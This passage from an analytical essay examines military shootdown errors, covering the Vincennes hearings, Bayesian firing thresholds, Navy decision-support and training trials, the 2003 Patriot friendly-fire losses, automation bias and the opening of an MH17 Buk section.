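The American Psychological Association helped arrange a House Armed Services Committee hearing on the psychology of the shootdown, held on October 6, 1988. Silver, Daly and Styles (1988) summarized the testimony in *COSSA Washington Update*, a newsletter for social scientists. Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan considered the reported descent the most striking error. He noted that the Pentagon's investigators had traced it to the crew's expectations and called this explanation "certainly consistent with psychological research on judgment".

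Nisbett also said that an error can spread under stress because "people may treat other people's judgments as fact" (Squires, 1988, *Peril for Pilots*). This fits the testimony of Rogers's adviser, who told investigators he had no reason to doubt the men reporting to him.

Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas put more weight on teamwork. He saw a failure of coordination in the control room. He also said most military personnel believe stress doesn't affect them, and argued that a crew that knew otherwise might have stopped to double-check. Richard Pew, a psychologist at the research company BBN, added that people make more errors when they must leave one task unfinished to start another, as several of the crew had to do during the gunboat fight.

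Pew also warned that operators tend to give a computer's recommendation more authority than it deserves. That danger is real, but it does not describe this case well, because the computer's altitude was correct and people labeled the aircraft an F-14.

The witnesses disagreed about how seriously the armed forces took such research. Paul Slovic of the University of Oregon said that the military made little use of existing knowledge about decisions under stress and seemed unwilling to pay for more. Stephen Zornetzer of the Office of Naval Research replied that every service understood the importance of human factors. The Navy later funded a large program on the subject, partly because of the *Vincennes*.

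### Stress or organization

Stress was the first explanation to reach the public. In early August 1988, before the Pentagon released its findings, the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relayed a report that investigators blamed the stress of a first battle. Crist also recommended that the Navy consider testing how stress affected crews in modern warships' control rooms.

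Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, compared the recorded data with what witnesses remembered and interviewed Captain Rogers for her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). She concluded that stress had mattered less than investigators thought. In her view, the crew had failed to distinguish two aircraft, mainly because the control room lacked negative feedback, the engineering term for a signal that corrects a system as it drifts, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm.

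Dotterway's first claim supports Rogers's account, in which a changed track number led the crew to read another aircraft's data. The ship's tapes are consistent with this but don't prove it. A statistical comparison can show how much the crew's memories differed from the recordings, but not which aircraft an operator was looking at.

Her point about feedback has better support. Rogers had seated his best air defense officer beside him as an adviser. That left the post of air warfare coordinator to an officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist wrote that the change "in effect denied a double check" on reports from the operators tracking aircraft, though he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this. Fogarty recommended strengthening the coordinator's position and relieving the adviser of his radio duties.

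Scenario fulfillment may explain why one man reported a descent, while weak organization, which left his report unchecked, explains why it reached the captain uncorrected. Stress could have contributed to both. The distinction matters mostly for prevention, because it is easier to reorganize a ship's watch than to make its crew calm.

### How much evidence justifies firing

Expecting an attack can be reasonable, because an unknown aircraft is more likely to be hostile during a battle and a crew has good reason to take that into account. Probability theory can be used to separate reasonable expectation from distortion.

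Let H mean that an aircraft is hostile and N that it is not, and let E be a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after the crew has seen the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E):

P(H | E) / P(N | E) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | N)]

The left side is the posterior odds of an attack, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which reflect the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often hostile aircraft produce this evidence than harmless ones do. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against an attack. If several pieces of evidence are independent given the aircraft's true intent, the crew can multiply their ratios.

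The resulting probability goes into the same firing rule as before. Firing has the lower expected cost when:

P(hostile) > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 4, or 20 percent, during a battle and 1 to 99 on a quiet day. The aircraft is closing on the ship and not answering the radio, which together have a likelihood ratio of 3. A military transponder code has a ratio of 10, and a climb has a ratio of 1/3.

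| Situation | Calculation | Posterior odds | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle, military code, altitude unknown | 1/4 × 3 × 10 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Battle, military code, climbing | 1/4 × 3 × 10 × 1/3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Battle, no military code, climbing | 1/4 × 3 × 1/3 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Quiet day, military code, altitude unknown | 1/99 × 3 × 10 | 0.30 | 23% |

A captain who considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad would have a threshold of 50 percent. In the battle he would fire on a climbing aircraft with a military code, but not on one without it. Correcting the altitude alone would therefore not save the aircraft, but also removing the stray code would. If he considered a miss nine times worse, his threshold would be 10 percent and he would fire in all four cases.

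The estimated likelihood of an attack depends heavily on the prior odds. The same code, silence and closing course make an attack 88 percent likely during the battle but 23 percent likely on a quiet day. The prior is also the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has a useful count of how many aircraft leaving a joint civil and military airfield during a gunfight are attackers.

In scenario fulfillment, the crew in effect counts its expectation twice. Its reasons to expect an attack have already raised the prior odds from 1:99 to 1:4. If the same expectation makes an operator misread a climb as a descent, it also changes the evidence. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 3 for a descent and 1/3 for a climb. The mistake then multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, raising the probability from 71 to 96 percent.

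Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, object to using this kind of calculation as a model for crews. They argue that an officer cannot plan against an aircraft that is 70 percent hostile, because the real aircraft is either hostile or not. They also think that averaging conflicting evidence discards useful information, since a conflict may show that one of the crew's assumptions is wrong.

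Their second objection is especially relevant to the *Vincennes*. The ratio of 10 for a military code applies only if the reply came from the aircraft being assessed. When an aircraft with a military code also climbs like an airliner, a good officer should ask whether the code belongs to it. The formula can account for that doubt only if someone thinks to lower the ratio, so it is more useful for examining a decision or designing a procedure than for deciding in the last minute.

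### Several voices, one source

People in a control room hear each other, so several reports may contain only one piece of evidence. Suppose three crew members announce the military code on the quiet day in the example. If each report were independent evidence with a ratio of 10, the three would multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000, raising its probability to 97 percent.

Now suppose the second and third people are only repeating what they heard the first one say. They would repeat it whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. The correct probability is still 23 percent. In general, the second report's ratio has to take account of the first:

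P(second report | first report, H) / P(second report | first report, N)

Reports can also share a source even when no one is repeating what someone else said. Three people who read the same display can catch one another's reading mistakes, but if the display shows a reply from the wrong aircraft, all three will be wrong. A useful second check comes from a source unlikely to share the same error, such as another instrument or an operator who has not yet heard the answer. It is therefore better to ask an operator "What is its altitude?" than "Is it still descending?", which suggests an answer.

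Admiral Crowe noticed this problem in the evidence from the *Vincennes*. Three other crew members had supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe wrote that it was not clear they had reached that conclusion independently. He thought a crew could not double-check every piece of data in battle, but he wanted a senior air defense officer to confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire.

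### The order in which evidence arrives

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so a crew that weighed evidence this way would reach the same conclusion about an aircraft whether the reassuring information came first or last.

*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) tested trained Patriot officers on air defense simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. The officers received the same information in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed both how they identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it.

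Leonard Adelman later linked the direction of the effect to whether an officer could explain away the newest information. If he could, his first impression prevailed; otherwise, the newest information carried more weight. If an aircraft followed a safe corridor and then left it, for example, an officer who thought the pilot was avoiding bad weather could keep calling it friendly, while one who saw no innocent reason might now call it hostile.

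In an undated talk, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman reported that the order of reports affected two-person teams as well as individuals, so a second person was not a reliable safeguard. Two people who receive the same reports in the same order may well form the same first impression.

An order effect isn't always an error, because in real operations the sequence itself can carry information. An aircraft that leaves a safe corridor may be doing something different from one that joins it, and experienced officers may be matching the whole sequence to a pattern they know. But an order effect is still a risk for a crew, because the order in which reports arrive over a headset often depends on who gets a chance to speak.

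### Better displays: the TADMUS trials

The Navy's main response was a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the program's researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated missions near a coast. The officers used existing equipment, faced ambiguous aircraft and had little time.

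The officers made several errors that resembled those on the *Vincennes*. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a descending aircraft as ascending, or the reverse, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the exercise regardless of new information. The officers were not in combat, so such mistakes can happen without it. However, the tests deliberately put them under time pressure, so the results do not show that stress is unimportant.

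Related studies of how officers assess a situation found that 87 percent of information exchanges involved matching events to something familiar, and 12 percent involved building a new explanation. The officers chose what to do almost entirely by recognizing a tactic that fit the rules of engagement.

To account for these habits and limits, the researchers designed a display that organized information but left the decision to the officers. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so officers no longer had to remember earlier readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions needed to believe it. A refined version added an arrow showing whether the altitude was rising or falling, similar to the indication Crowe had wanted on the large screens.

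Eight expert teams tested an early version. The trial focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display added to the standard equipment and two without it. The researchers varied the order to limit the effects of practice. At set times they asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

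With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not at the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They spent less time exchanging basic data and asked fewer questions about speed and altitude.

These results suggest that the display reduced misses. Its effect on false alarms is much less clear, because Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. Teams warned aircraft, or pointed fire-control radar at them, about as often with the display as without it. The officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but the trial did not measure whether it had that effect. The trial also could not show which part of the display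 had helped.

### Training crews to doubt the first story

Cohen and colleagues tried to improve judgment without changing the equipment. They analyzed interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. In one, an aircraft appeared at close range in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, flew toward a US ship without answering the radio, and then began to circle.

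The tactical action officer suspected an attack and thought the aircraft was circling because its radar had failed. The captain considered another explanation, that a friendly pilot with a broken radio was flying a triangular recognition pattern badly. Both explanations required broken equipment, but the captain thought an attacker was unlikely to circle in plain view. He kept the ship's weapons ready and held fire, and the aircraft turned out to be friendly.

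The training taught officers to reason this way. They built a story around their assessment, compared it with the evidence, and considered how many doubtful assumptions it needed. In one exercise, the instructor told them that an infallible crystal ball showed their conclusion was false, and they had to explain how the same evidence could have arisen. If they succeeded, the instructor said that explanation was false too, and they had to find another.

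The researchers tested the training at two Navy schools, in Newport, Rhode Island, and Monterey, California. Officers at both had served for 9.5 years on average, though those at Newport had more experience in ships' control rooms. Each officer worked alone on simulated scenarios, which the researchers paused three times to ask what the officer thought a particular aircraft or vessel intended.

| | Newport | Monterey |
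| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 60 officers: 40 trained, 20 in a control group | 35 officers, tested before and after training |
| Training | 90 minutes, on the same day as the tests | Two two-hour sessions, with tests on other days |
| Conflicting evidence found at each pause | 1.4 items with training, 0.9 without | 1.6 items before, 2.6 after |
| Possible assessments offered at each pause | 3.6 with training, 3.3 without (not statistically significant) | 2.7 before, 3.8 after |
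| Agreement with an expert, in one of two scenarios | 77% with training, 43% without | 60% before, 81% after |

In each study, training improved agreement with the expert in one scenario and made no difference in the other. The improvement at Monterey was statistically significant only at the first pause, and there was no control group, so some of it could have come from practice. "Accuracy" here meant agreement with one person, the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios. The training did not seem to make officers less confident in their assessments.

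Training came closest to reducing false alarms in one Newport scenario, in which an approaching track could have been part of a search and rescue mission or of an attack using the rescue as cover. Untrained officers were more likely to call the track hostile, and they tended to send fighters toward it or point fire-control radar at it. Trained officers tended to offer help, as the expert did. The differences in their actions fell just short of statistical significance.

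It is unknown whether participants would have missed more real attacks. They could say what they intended to do but could not fire, and few in either group wanted to fire. If officers became less willing to call aircraft hostile, airliners would be safer, but a real attacker could also get through, as happened to the *Stark* in 1987. An experiment would have to count both kinds of error across a mix of real attacks and harmless flights to show that training improves judgment rather than just making officers more reluctant to fire.

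Because waiting too long could be dangerous, Cohen and colleagues taught officers to keep thinking only when the risk of delay was acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation was unusual or unclear. More experienced officers often found extra time by asking what this particular enemy would have to do before launching, instead of assuming that it would fire at its weapon's maximum range. Some officers also planned for the possibility that they were wrong by specifying in advance what would make them fire. In the Newport study, an average of 13 percent of trained officers did this at each pause, compared with 6 percent of the control group.

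## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Training officers to doubt their first interpretation of a radar track assumes that they formed it themselves. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the software in Patriot batteries did much of the interpreting. It classified each track and displayed the result as an icon, and the crew had at most a minute or two to decide whether to believe it. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. They hit no airliner, but these losses are the closest recorded parallel to the *Vincennes* problem with a computer doing the classifying.

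The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly when the system misclassified it as a missile.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck, killing both men aboard instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British board of inquiry. The board had statements from both American and British witnesses.

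The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The software identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria had to cover the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the known threat from Iraq.

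A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the label. The Patriot crew queried the track and got no answer. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure in the IFF set that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew could follow the procedure for flying without IFF only if they knew the set had failed.

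The battery could also have checked the Tornado using Mode 1, an unencrypted code used by all coalition aircraft over Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. However, if the Tornado's IFF set had lost power altogether, it would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board called this isolation from headquarters "autonomous" operation; the term did not refer to automatic firing. The board believed that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF set was not working.

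The British summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not name the operating mode. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the target. This presumably refers to the Tornado, because the launch at the F/A-18 was automatic. If so, a person gave the order to fire for a reason that came from the software.

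The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how well the system suited its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew might have had time to wait for that if they had a minute, but hardly if they had only 10 seconds.

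American and British investigators also emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The British approach explains more, because some transponders will fail in a campaign of thousands of flights, and a defense system that treats each failure as evidence of a missile will eventually fire on a friendly aircraft. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) similarly argues for studying how the parts of such a system interact instead of looking for the one that failed.

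### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries switched their launchers to standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in principle gave a person the final decision.

Pilots were already nervous about the Patriots. Two days after the Tornado loss, an American F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, named the Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

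On April 2, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command center, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same track and concluded that it was a missile heading for its own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a Central Command summary according to which these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a single flaw could cause the same error in both.

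The officer in charge at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the battery was still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. White radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade, but the missiles reached him in less than 10 seconds. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story from December 2004, reports that Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing a launcher to launch status.

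The new safeguard put a person in the firing sequence, but he did not understand that his order would start a launch. Such a safeguard works only if everyone who can lift the hold knows what the machine will do when they lift it.

It is less clear what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, but in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false track and there was no missile. The interceptor, a new type called the PAC-3, switched on its own radar seeker near the predicted position to search for a missile and detected White's jet.

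Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, described how such a ghost might arise in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars are following the same aircraft, one may pick up an echo of the other's pulse and calculate the wrong distance. A timing error of 10 microseconds shifts the apparent position by about 1.5 kilometers, because a pulse travels 3 kilometers in that time and the radar halves that distance to account for the round trip. If the error grew by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would appear to move at 1.5 kilometers a second, as fast as a ballistic missile.

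If the missile track was a ghost, better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, because the system was classifying something that did not exist. A working transponder might not have saved him either, because it would have identified his jet as friendly without showing that the track was false.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the crews saw. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown and relied on Army sources for the event itself. They told him that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. Pressing one tab would have shown whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

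About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began showing the other F/A-18 as a missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and held fire while they examined the data. The next day, the crew that had killed White saw 15 missile tracks at once. They had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire alone, but the officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so these details come from people's memories. If they are right, crews with the same equipment could reject a false label when they had time to check it or had recently learned to distrust the display.

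### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the first 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attacking missile. When attacking missiles are that rare, even a very good classifier raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose, hypothetically, that software correctly labels 99 percent of missiles and mislabels only 0.1 percent of friendly flights:

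True alarms: 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9

False alarms: 41,000 × 0.001 = 41

Share of alarms that are real: 8.9 / (8.9 + 41) ≈ 18%

For a missile label to be right even half the time, the software could mislabel no more than about one harmless flight in 4,600. Catching all nine missiles instead of 99 percent of them would barely make the labels more reliable, because nearly all the errors come from the 41,000 harmless flights.

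An independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. If friendly transponders fail to answer 5 percent of the time and the battery fires only on tracks that do not answer, the 41 false alarms fall to about 2, and roughly 81 percent of the remaining alarms are real. If transponders fail half the time, about 20 false alarms remain. The Board's first criticism was that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had ever pushed through a lasting repair.

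The real Patriots did much better than the imaginary classifier, hitting two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Hawley's 2007 study was based on engagements instead of sorties, and two of the 11 US engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

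The number of sorties also understates the system's opportunities for error, because several radars might observe one flight. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Testers would need about three million observations without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below one in a million. No test range can provide that many, so much of the evidence about rare errors has to come from wars.

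Firing can be justified even when the base rate is low. Under the firing-threshold rule, a crew would fire at 18 percent if it considered a miss about five times worse than a false alarm, and intelligence briefings had predicted missiles with chemical warheads near Karbala. The Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile is harder to defend, because those missiles normally come from aircraft and the Iraqi air force was not flying. Postol told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that there was therefore no reason ever to fire at an airplane. On the third day of the war, a crew could not be sure that Iraqi jets would stay on the ground, but the software's criteria did not include whether Iraqi jets were flying.

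### Crews trained to trust the system

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the problem to the origin of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and its automatic mode gives operators few opportunities to intervene.

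The Army had seen signs of this during the 1991 Gulf War. When the air war began, computers directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Patriots were reacting to false targets two days before the first real missile attack on the area, and units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley writes that the Army still came out of the war more confident in the automatic mode, and then cut its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. A member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him it "predicted everything that happened".

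General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation had turned operators into supervisors who mostly watched, but who had to notice a rare mistake and correct it at once, with little recent practice at the task they were taking over. Hawley argues that this takes more expertise than working the system by hand, while the Army acted as if it took less. Crews practiced rote drills and often moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an Army briefing, that some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

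Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would catch these errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

His explanation fits both losses. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognize generic threats, not false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who readied the launchers did not understand what the system would do. The remedy is less clear. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, but Hawley has come to doubt that people can supervise such a system reliably, and he writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job. If he is right, adding a person to the sequence may not help much unless that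 person also has more time and an independent source of information.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ask whether the Army simply relied too much on the Patriot system. The Navy is a good comparison because its Aegis system can also identify tracks and launch missiles automatically.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
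| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic firing | Available; a person can stop it | Available; a person can stop it |
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors work on identifying a track, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may fail |
| Fatal error | Crews accepted false missile labels in 2003 | The *Vincennes* crew misread or overlooked correct data in 1988 |

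Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizations can use similar machines in very different ways and that neither way rules out disaster. That conclusion is sound, but their comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer. It compares one ship facing an unknown aircraft in 1988 with batteries facing ballistic missiles in 2003, and nobody knows how many errors each approach prevented. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, so it can't establish how the *Vincennes* crew had trained before the 1988 shootdown.

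The Patriot errors have been attributed to automation bias, which means following a machine even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. This fits the F/A-18 case fairly well, because the crew could have checked the track's speed by pressing one button. It fits the Tornado case less well. That crew had a missile label, a closing track and no IFF reply, all consistent with an incoming missile. It had little contrary evidence to ignore, so a warning about automation bias would not have given it anything else to check.

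### Ding's procurement argument

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the *Vincennes* and Patriot failures both began with how the Pentagon bought software. Under the waterfall model, officials set the requirements first, a contractor builds the system to match, and the people who will use it try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Operators can end up with confusing displays and with hazards that are undiscovered, or known but not fixed.

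His best evidence on the *Vincennes* is the recollection of Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar, earlier systems. In the mid-1970s he argued unsuccessfully for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for much the same thing. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy would discuss RCA's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

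Tests had already shown that the Patriot system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. Ding finds the same pattern in a Patriot failure of 1991, when a software timing error let an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists had written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

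Ding tests his argument against two established theories. According to normal accidents theory, complex, tightly linked systems inevitably fail in ways nobody foresaw. Ding replies that people had foreseen much of what went wrong with Patriot. In the theory of high reliability organizations, experienced people and a strong safety culture can prevent accidents even in hazardous work, but Ding thinks even expert crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

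He concedes that the ghost tracks fit normal accidents theory best, because they were hard to predict. But they were already known by April 2003. Riggs had seen false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, and once watched a contractor burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had the same problem, but units in Kuwait never heard about it. This is another known hazard that nobody fixed in time, though the immediate failure was in communication between Army units rather than between the Army and its contractor.

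Waterfall procurement can't by itself explain why these systems failed when they did, because the Pentagon bought most of its software that way, including software in systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. Ding's example of a better method is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where mistakes had very different consequences. An altitude indicator might have corrected the *Vincennes* crew's report of a descent, but it would not have removed the stray military code. Ding's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why crews had such poor tools, including a missile definition so broad that a landing Tornado fitted it.

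### Is 2003 a verdict on automation?

Automated Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that people cannot run a ballistic missile engagement by hand and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking everything. Distrusting the system would therefore also endanger soldiers on the ground.

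Much of what failed in 2003 had little to do with automation. The Tornado's transponder was not working, the battery's radios were still in transit, and planners had set return routes without considering where the Patriots were. A crew classifying the track by hand, lacking the same information, might well have fired too, since the *Vincennes* crew fired with better information. The Army could also have narrowed the software's criteria for classifying a track as a missile to suit Iraq without making the system any less automatic.

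People also took part in both decisions, so neither loss shows what software would do alone. If Riggs's sources are right, a fully automatic system might have done worse. They described hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and two ended in the loss of a friendly aircraft. Nobody knows how many of the others would have led to a launch without a person to intervene, but the officers who ignored 15 missile symbols on April 3 probably prevented at least one launch. The two losses are better evidence against having software label tracks and relying on a hurried person, with no separate source of information, to catch its mistakes.

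### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the Army batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The British board's reviewer recommended an IFF check with controllers after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

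In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, including satellite radio for battalion command posts. It later tested new software and a larger battalion control room, the Fire Coordination Center, which would take over firing decisions from the small crew in the van. The Army modeled this center on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, the same type of room where the *Vincennes* crew had made its mistakes.

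Training also changed, and now includes situations like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question the system's labels. But in a 2006 test of the new software and control room, Hawley's team found that friendly fire and the conditions leading to it were still far too common. In 2017 he reported that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Courses were not much longer than before, and crews were still moving on before they had mastered the job.

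## MH17 and a launcher working alone, 2014

The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines MH17 on July 17, 2014, was operating a single launcher vehicle from a system designed to fight as a group, apparently without the group's search radar or command post. The crew also had nothing like the larger control room that the US Army tested for Patriot after 2003.

MH17, a Boeing 777 with 298 people aboard, was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur at 33,000 feet. Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only below 32,000 feet, and airliners were still crossing above that height. At 16:20 local time a missile exploded beside the cockpit, killing everyone aboard. The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* identified the warhead as a 9N314M and concluded that a Buk system had launched the missile from somewhere within an area of 320 square kilometers.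 Russian-backed separatists of the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic (DPR) were fighting the Ukrainian army there.

Unlike the *Vincennes* investigators, those who studied MH17 have no recording from the weapon system and no testimony from the launcher's crew. They know very little about what happened inside the launcher, although they know a lot about how it arrived and left.

### What one launcher could see

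A complete Buk system, which equips one Russian battalion, has 11 vehicles. The Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) lists a command vehicle, a radar vehicle, six launchers with their own radars and three without. A launcher with its own radar is called a TELAR (transporter erector launcher and radar). Its crew is normally a commander, two operators and a driver. The commander talks to battalion or brigade headquarters, and nobody else aboard has the authority to launch.

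A TELAR can also operate alone. According to *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* (2014), its Soviet designers expected NATO to attack the search radar with radar-homing missiles, so they gave the launcher backup modes in case that radar was lost. The launcher's radar then displays the targets within range, and an operator can lock on to one, illuminate it and fire. These modes bypass two safeguards in the search radar, a full IFF set and a function that recognizes aircraft types from their echoes. The designers meant the backup modes as a last resort for launcher operators, who had less training than the crew of the command vehicle.

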